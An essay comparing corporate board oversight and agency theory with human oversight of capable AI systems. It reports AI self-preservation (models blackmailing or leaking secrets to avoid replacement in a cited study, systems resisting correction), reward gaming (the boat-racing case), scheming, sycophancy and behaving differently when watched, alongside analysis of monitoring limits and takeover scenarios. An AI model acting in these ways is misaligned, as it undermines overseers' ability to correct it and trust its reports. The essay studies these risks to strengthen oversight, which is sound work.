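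The average effect of a staggered board is therefore probably small, and it differs between companies. Protection from shareholders seems most useful where managers work on projects that outsiders find hard to judge, which fits what Duchin and colleagues found about outside directors. It is least useful at mature companies with few rivals, where little else restrains managers.

Institutional investors have mostly pressed for the same rule against staggered boards at every company. About 60% of large American companies had staggered boards in the 1990s. Only a small minority of the S&P 500 still do, though many companies still have one when they go public. A uniform policy is easy for index managers to apply, but the evidence suggests that some young, research-heavy companies would do better keeping a staggered board.

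## What does this show about human authority over capable AI systems?

Staggered boards seem to help companies whose work is hard for outsiders to judge, so a principal who knows little may sometimes do better to leave a capable agent alone. People who set goals for AI systems more capable than themselves need to know whether they could safely do the same. Several AI researchers have compared the alignment problem, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, with the problem of owners and managers.

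### Do smarter agents do more harm?

In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at achieving easily measured goals, such as raising reported profits or reducing complaints to the police. In this scenario, people gradually lose the ability to tell whether the things they care about are improving. Some systems also seek influence, and humans eventually lose control.

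In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that research on agency does not support this fear. He thought it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to activity, so that people who get twice as much done lose about twice as much. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions and noisy results, but intelligence is not among them. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the losses are still modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspected that the child would be better off with more capable managers to choose from.

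Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England but took his throne instead. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. These examples prove little, because advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. Armstrong's more important point was that economists study agents under strong institutions, where courts enforce contracts and punish anyone who goes too far. If powerful AI systems could escape punishment, most of the literature would no longer apply.

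Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then searched the literature for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Even after consulting several contract theorists, they found only two such papers. They also distinguished two fears about AI. In Christiano's story, AI systems earn agency rents, meaning more than the minimum needed to get them to work, and later use this wealth to outweigh human influence. Agency models can help estimate these rents but do not cover what agents do with them. The other fear, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a system will take a catastrophic action its designers never thought of. Nearly all agency models exclude this possibility because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent.

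Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature neither supports nor refutes either story. They were less worried than Armstrong about enforcement because they thought people would soon stop using AI systems that they could not hold to an agreement. That seems optimistic if a company's rivals keep using such systems, or if a system breaks an agreement when it is too late for anyone to respond.

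In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, the agent's favourite project does the principal some good on average, so a more capable agent can't leave her worse off than having no project at all. Suppose instead that she expects the agent's favourite project to earn her $60, when it will cost her $50. If the agent finds this project half the time, and she approves it, she loses $25 on average. If the agent always finds it, she loses $50. A more capable agent now does her more harm, but only because she is wrong about what the agent wants and so approves a project she would otherwise reject.

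Hanson is therefore right that intelligence alone does not make agents harder to control. But he also lists hidden information, a lack of substitute agents and easy coordination among agents as things that make control harder, and all three could well be worse with more capable AI systems. His scaling argument is also about typical losses, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear a single loss from which nobody recovers. Shareholders can survive the failure of any one company by spreading their money over hundreds, but diversifying would not protect them from a loss of that kind.

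### Instructions that leave things out

Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this rule to an employment contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

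Contracts have gaps for much the same reasons as reward functions. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, careful drafting is expensive, and some things that matter can't be measured or proved in court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for gaps instead of treating each one as an accident.

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that carries boxes across a room. If the robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, it will knock over a vase in its path. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because courts, employers and ordinary decency add unwritten terms. Similarly, a chief executive's contract needn't list every form of theft, because the duty of loyalty in company law already covers them.

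Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI systems will also need to draw on outside norms. A fixed rule such as "never break anything" would fail if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, and would fail in a different way if the vase were sacred to the patients. Today's language models have an advantage over the robot because they have learned a great deal about human norms from what people write, but they may still give a norm too little weight.

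Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the same economics that explains Wells Fargo's fake accounts to argue that a designer should sometimes weaken a reward that works well. For example, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed might neglect courtesy to other drivers, which is much harder to score.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it merely earns a high reward at people's expense, as the boat did. A strongly strategic system would also resist correction, for example by withholding information so that its designers leave the reward alone. When executives resist a change, companies can pay them to leave. A strongly strategic AI might also need some inducement to accept a new goal, and its designers would have to plan for this when they chose the original one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard this part of their argument as speculative.

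### Pay and punishment

Shareholders can tie an executive's pay to results, but an AI system has no obvious use for a bonus. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that incentive pay relies on self-interest, which AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement) may not have. Developers could try to give agents a desire for money, but that would create the conflict of interest that incentive pay is meant to reduce. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar task, a problem that bonuses would not fix.

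*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a purchasing agent that places forty orders. The agent may rely on a seller's web page that its principal never saw and would not have trusted. The principal then suffers a residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense, even though the agent was not pursuing interests of its own.

Incentives still matter for the companies that supply AI agents, and ordinary agency theory works well for them because they want money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a supplier that chooses which AI model to run and how much computing to spend on a task, while the customer sees only the final output. Suppose a correct answer is worth $100 to the customer. A cheap model costs $1 to run and is right 60% of the time, and a better one costs $5 and is right 80% of the time. The better model adds $20 in expected value and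 $4 in cost, so a supplier that receives a share of the value will use it only if that share is at least 20%.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more willing to apply it to the AI systems themselves. They cite an Anthropic study in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets in simulated companies, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Rauba and colleagues sort scheming, AI researchers' term for a system secretly pursuing its own goals, into two familiar economic problems. A system that secretly acts against its principal now resembles a worker who shirks unseen, while one that behaves well until people trust it resembles a seller who conceals a car's defects until after the sale.

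These parallels suggest where to look for remedies but don't supply them. A used-car dealer can prove good faith with a warranty, because a warranty costs more to a dealer with bad cars. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an AI system's willingness to ask for human input might similarly be a sign of good alignment, since a system that shares its principal's goals loses little when a human overrides it. But they note that a misaligned system could ask constantly about harmless matters and never about those where it disagrees with its principal.

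### Where the comparison holds

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of Israeli boards and found that the boards received only one option for 99% of their decisions. A busy manager who asks an AI system for a recommendation is in much the same position. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority, even if managers still approve every decision.

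People who use AI depend on it for facts, as directors depend on executives. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how an ordinary business instruction affects what an AI system passes on. Eight language models acted as a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. Each reviewed documents that contained an ambiguous warning and a company expert's reassurance about it. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still too few to report to the regulator. Some instructions also told the model to maximise profitability, while cautioning it against both false alarms and missed risks.

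The models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials without the profit instruction and 60.5% with it. They acknowledged the risk in over 99% of trials either way, but rated it as less serious when told to pursue profit. The share of judgments that dismissed the risk rose by more than 15 percentage points for two models and hardly changed for three. In a further test without the caution about false alarms, a profit goal still made models more permissive, but a safety goal did not.

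The cases So chose were borderline, so it is hard to say which answer was right, and a board might welcome fewer alarms. The models were also older and mostly smaller than the best now available. But a board that gave the same instruction could lose warnings without anyone being disloyal. It would not have asked for less reporting, and it would have no way of knowing which warnings it had lost.

Overload is likely to be worse with AI than in companies. Directors can read perhaps half of an average set of board papers, but an AI agent may act thousands of times a day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) compares this to the span of control, the limit on how many subordinates one manager can supervise. Spot checks help with common faults but are less useful for rare ones. A person who checks 100 actions at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad action if one in 100 is bad, but only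 a 1% chance if one in 10,000 is. The person also has to recognise the bad action when they see it.

Executives also influence the people who judge them. Westphal found that chief executives responded to more independent boards with more flattery. AI systems have their own ways of influencing evaluators, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list several, including sycophancy (giving evaluators the answer they would prefer), manipulation and deception. A language model may flatter without planning to, because training that rewards it for pleasing human evaluators can produce flattery.

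An AI agent could also end up with reviewers it helped choose, much like a chief executive with a co-opted board. Some agents can create other agents to help them, and Kolt asks whether these should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human in charge. Coles and colleagues found that directors who had arrived before the chief executive were stricter, while formal independence explained little about how strict a board was. This is a reason for people to choose an AI agent's reviewers before it starts work, and without its help.

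When copies of one AI model check each other, they may all make the same mistake, like shareholders who follow the same proxy adviser. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, all three will miss only 0.8%, but three copies that always miss the same faults will still miss 20%.

In a small experiment by Anthropic, an AI agent called Claudius ran a shop. In the second phase, it got better tools and an AI "chief executive" to supervise it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the supervisor approved Claudius's requests for special deals eight times as often as it refused them, yet discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. As with human boards, the approval rate alone would have been misleading. The supervisor may have discouraged Claudius from offering deals, though the new tools could also explain the fall.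 However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model, so they may have shared blind spots.

### Where it breaks down

Most directors have been executives, or know many. They have felt greed, vanity and fear of dismissal themselves, so they can guess how a chief executive might be tempted. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that all theories of governance tacitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Legislatures can let a central bank set interest rates because they can still follow its reasons, judge its record and take the power back.

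Rost imagines giving a superintelligent system binding authority over a limited area, tests this arrangement against six requirements for legitimate government, such as accountability and the ability to correct mistakes, and concludes that it fails four. The requirements ordinarily work as separate safeguards, so if one fails, another may hold. But each depends on people being able to understand what the system is doing, and if people lose that ability, the safeguards weaken together. This philosophical argument concerns a system far beyond human understanding, and applies less to one whose work people can still partly follow. Many of the questions that Enron's directors failed to ask, such as how much Andrew Fastow was making, required little understanding of the business.

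Shareholders also have an unusually simple goal: most want their shares to rise in value, and the market prices those shares every day. The price is often wrong, but it lets people who know nothing about a business see that investors are worried, and it lets a better-informed outsider profit from fixing the problem. An activist who buys 5% of a badly run company can earn millions by exposing its faults. People who use AI want many things that have no price, and they disagree about them. Outsiders also can't profit by buying a stake in an AI system with the wrong goals and correcting it.

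Above all, boards and shareholders get a lot of outside help in overseeing management. WorldCom's directors could reject Scott Sullivan's explanation because a second accounting firm contradicted him. Laboratory workers exposed Theranos, and employees reveal more corporate frauds than auditors do. Large human schemes need many helpers, any of whom may report the scheme out of conscience or resentment. By contrast, a thousand copies of one AI model might all cooperate or all object. If the most capable systems come from a few companies, there may also be few independent experts able to contradict them.

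Courts could still act against the people and companies behind an AI system. Gabison and Xian note that American law can already hold a principal liable for carelessly choosing or supervising an agent, and they examine how this might apply to AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further, proposing legal entities through which AI agents could own and spend resources. Courts could then monitor those resources, and agents with something to lose would have less reason to break the rules. This would partly answer Armstrong for systems that need the legal economy, but not for one that could ignore the courts.

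### What developers can do that boards cannot

A board has to accept its chief executive's character as it is, but AI developers can train a system towards the motives they want, look inside it for signs of other motives, and change it if they are dissatisfied. They can also test it far more thoroughly. With the figures used earlier, a board should attribute only 67% of a shortfall to its chief executive after eight years of results, because the rest could be luck. After 1,000 independent trials of an AI system, the share attributable to the system would be 99.6% by the same formula.

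So's experiment shows how useful it is to test the same model repeatedly. He gave it the same document 50 times under each set of instructions, so he could attribute the difference in results to a single paragraph. Nobody can do this with directors, which is why research on boards relies on sudden deaths and changes in the law. Park compared a model before and after training in values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less willing to change a recommendation when the circumstances changed.

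Repeating a test averages out luck but does not remove a systematic difference between the test and real use. Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that some models try to work out whether they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour to the oversight they expect. If a system behaves better under observation, even a thousand trials would not show how it behaves unobserved. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that an AI agent can keep learning after it receives authority, so the system in use may no longer be the one that passed the test. Looking inside a model could help with both problems, but Rost notes that current methods pick out individual features and do not explain whole decisions.

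These advantages also belong mainly to the developer. Park points out that a company using a commercial model can rewrite its instructions but cannot undo its training. If training makes the model favour one option almost every time, shifting it to an even split is much harder. On Park's measure of distance, the shift from 99% to 50% is about three times as large as the shift from 90% to 50%. The company's managers are still responsible for decisions made within limits the developer has set.

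### Which safeguards have company evidence behind them?

**Independent sources of information** are best supported by the evidence. Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors helped only where they could easily get information about the company. At Enron, WorldCom and Theranos, employees below the top executives knew of or suspected wrongdoing before the board did. For AI, the equivalent would be records that the system cannot edit, original data that does not pass through it, and AI reviewers built on different models.

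Adams and Ferreira's remedy for executives who withhold information is a friendlier board, which would be hard to apply to AI systems. An AI system that knows more than its overseers would gain little from their advice, so leniency would not make it more candid. Developers would have to train it to report truthfully whether or not that served its other goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also raise the possibility of designing a system to ignore what its overseers know about it, so that their checks would not affect its work.

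Requiring several options for each decision would reduce the power of whoever would otherwise propose only one, but the evidence suggests that the benefit depends on who writes the options. When Israeli directors asked for alternatives, they usually wanted to know which one management preferred. Shareholders chose more actively at ExxonMobil, where two rival sides had each looked for faults in the other's case. An AI system that supplies three options can easily include two bad ones. Asking it again may not help, because a system that favours one answer 99% of the time will give that answer ten times in a row about 90% of the time. Getting options from competing systems and asking each to criticise the others would be closer to the ExxonMobil contest. But if suppliers train their systems on similar data and values, the rivals may agree too readily.

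**Reserved powers** are decisions that the principal keeps, such as approving large payments or shutting the system down. As Aghion and Tirole advised, a principal should keep familiar decisions and the most dangerous ones, and can demand checkable proof of safety before approving the rest. Principals can apply these limits to the system's helpers too. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes that no agent should be able to give another more authority than it has.

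A right to say no is of little use to people who can't bear the consequences of using it, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A company that relied on one AI system for all its work might find shutting it down just as damaging. To make a shutdown practical, the company would need a tested replacement, such as an older model or one from a rival supplier, and staff who could still do the essential work without either system.

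Few AI companies have given their boards a clear role in such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 AI developers and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. OpenAI scored among the highest because its policy lets the board reverse management's decisions and demand reports. At most of the others, the chief executive had considerable discretion over whether to go ahead with a system. Even with a clear role, directors would learn about a system's dangers largely from the executives who wanted to release it, and those executives would increasingly get their information from AI.
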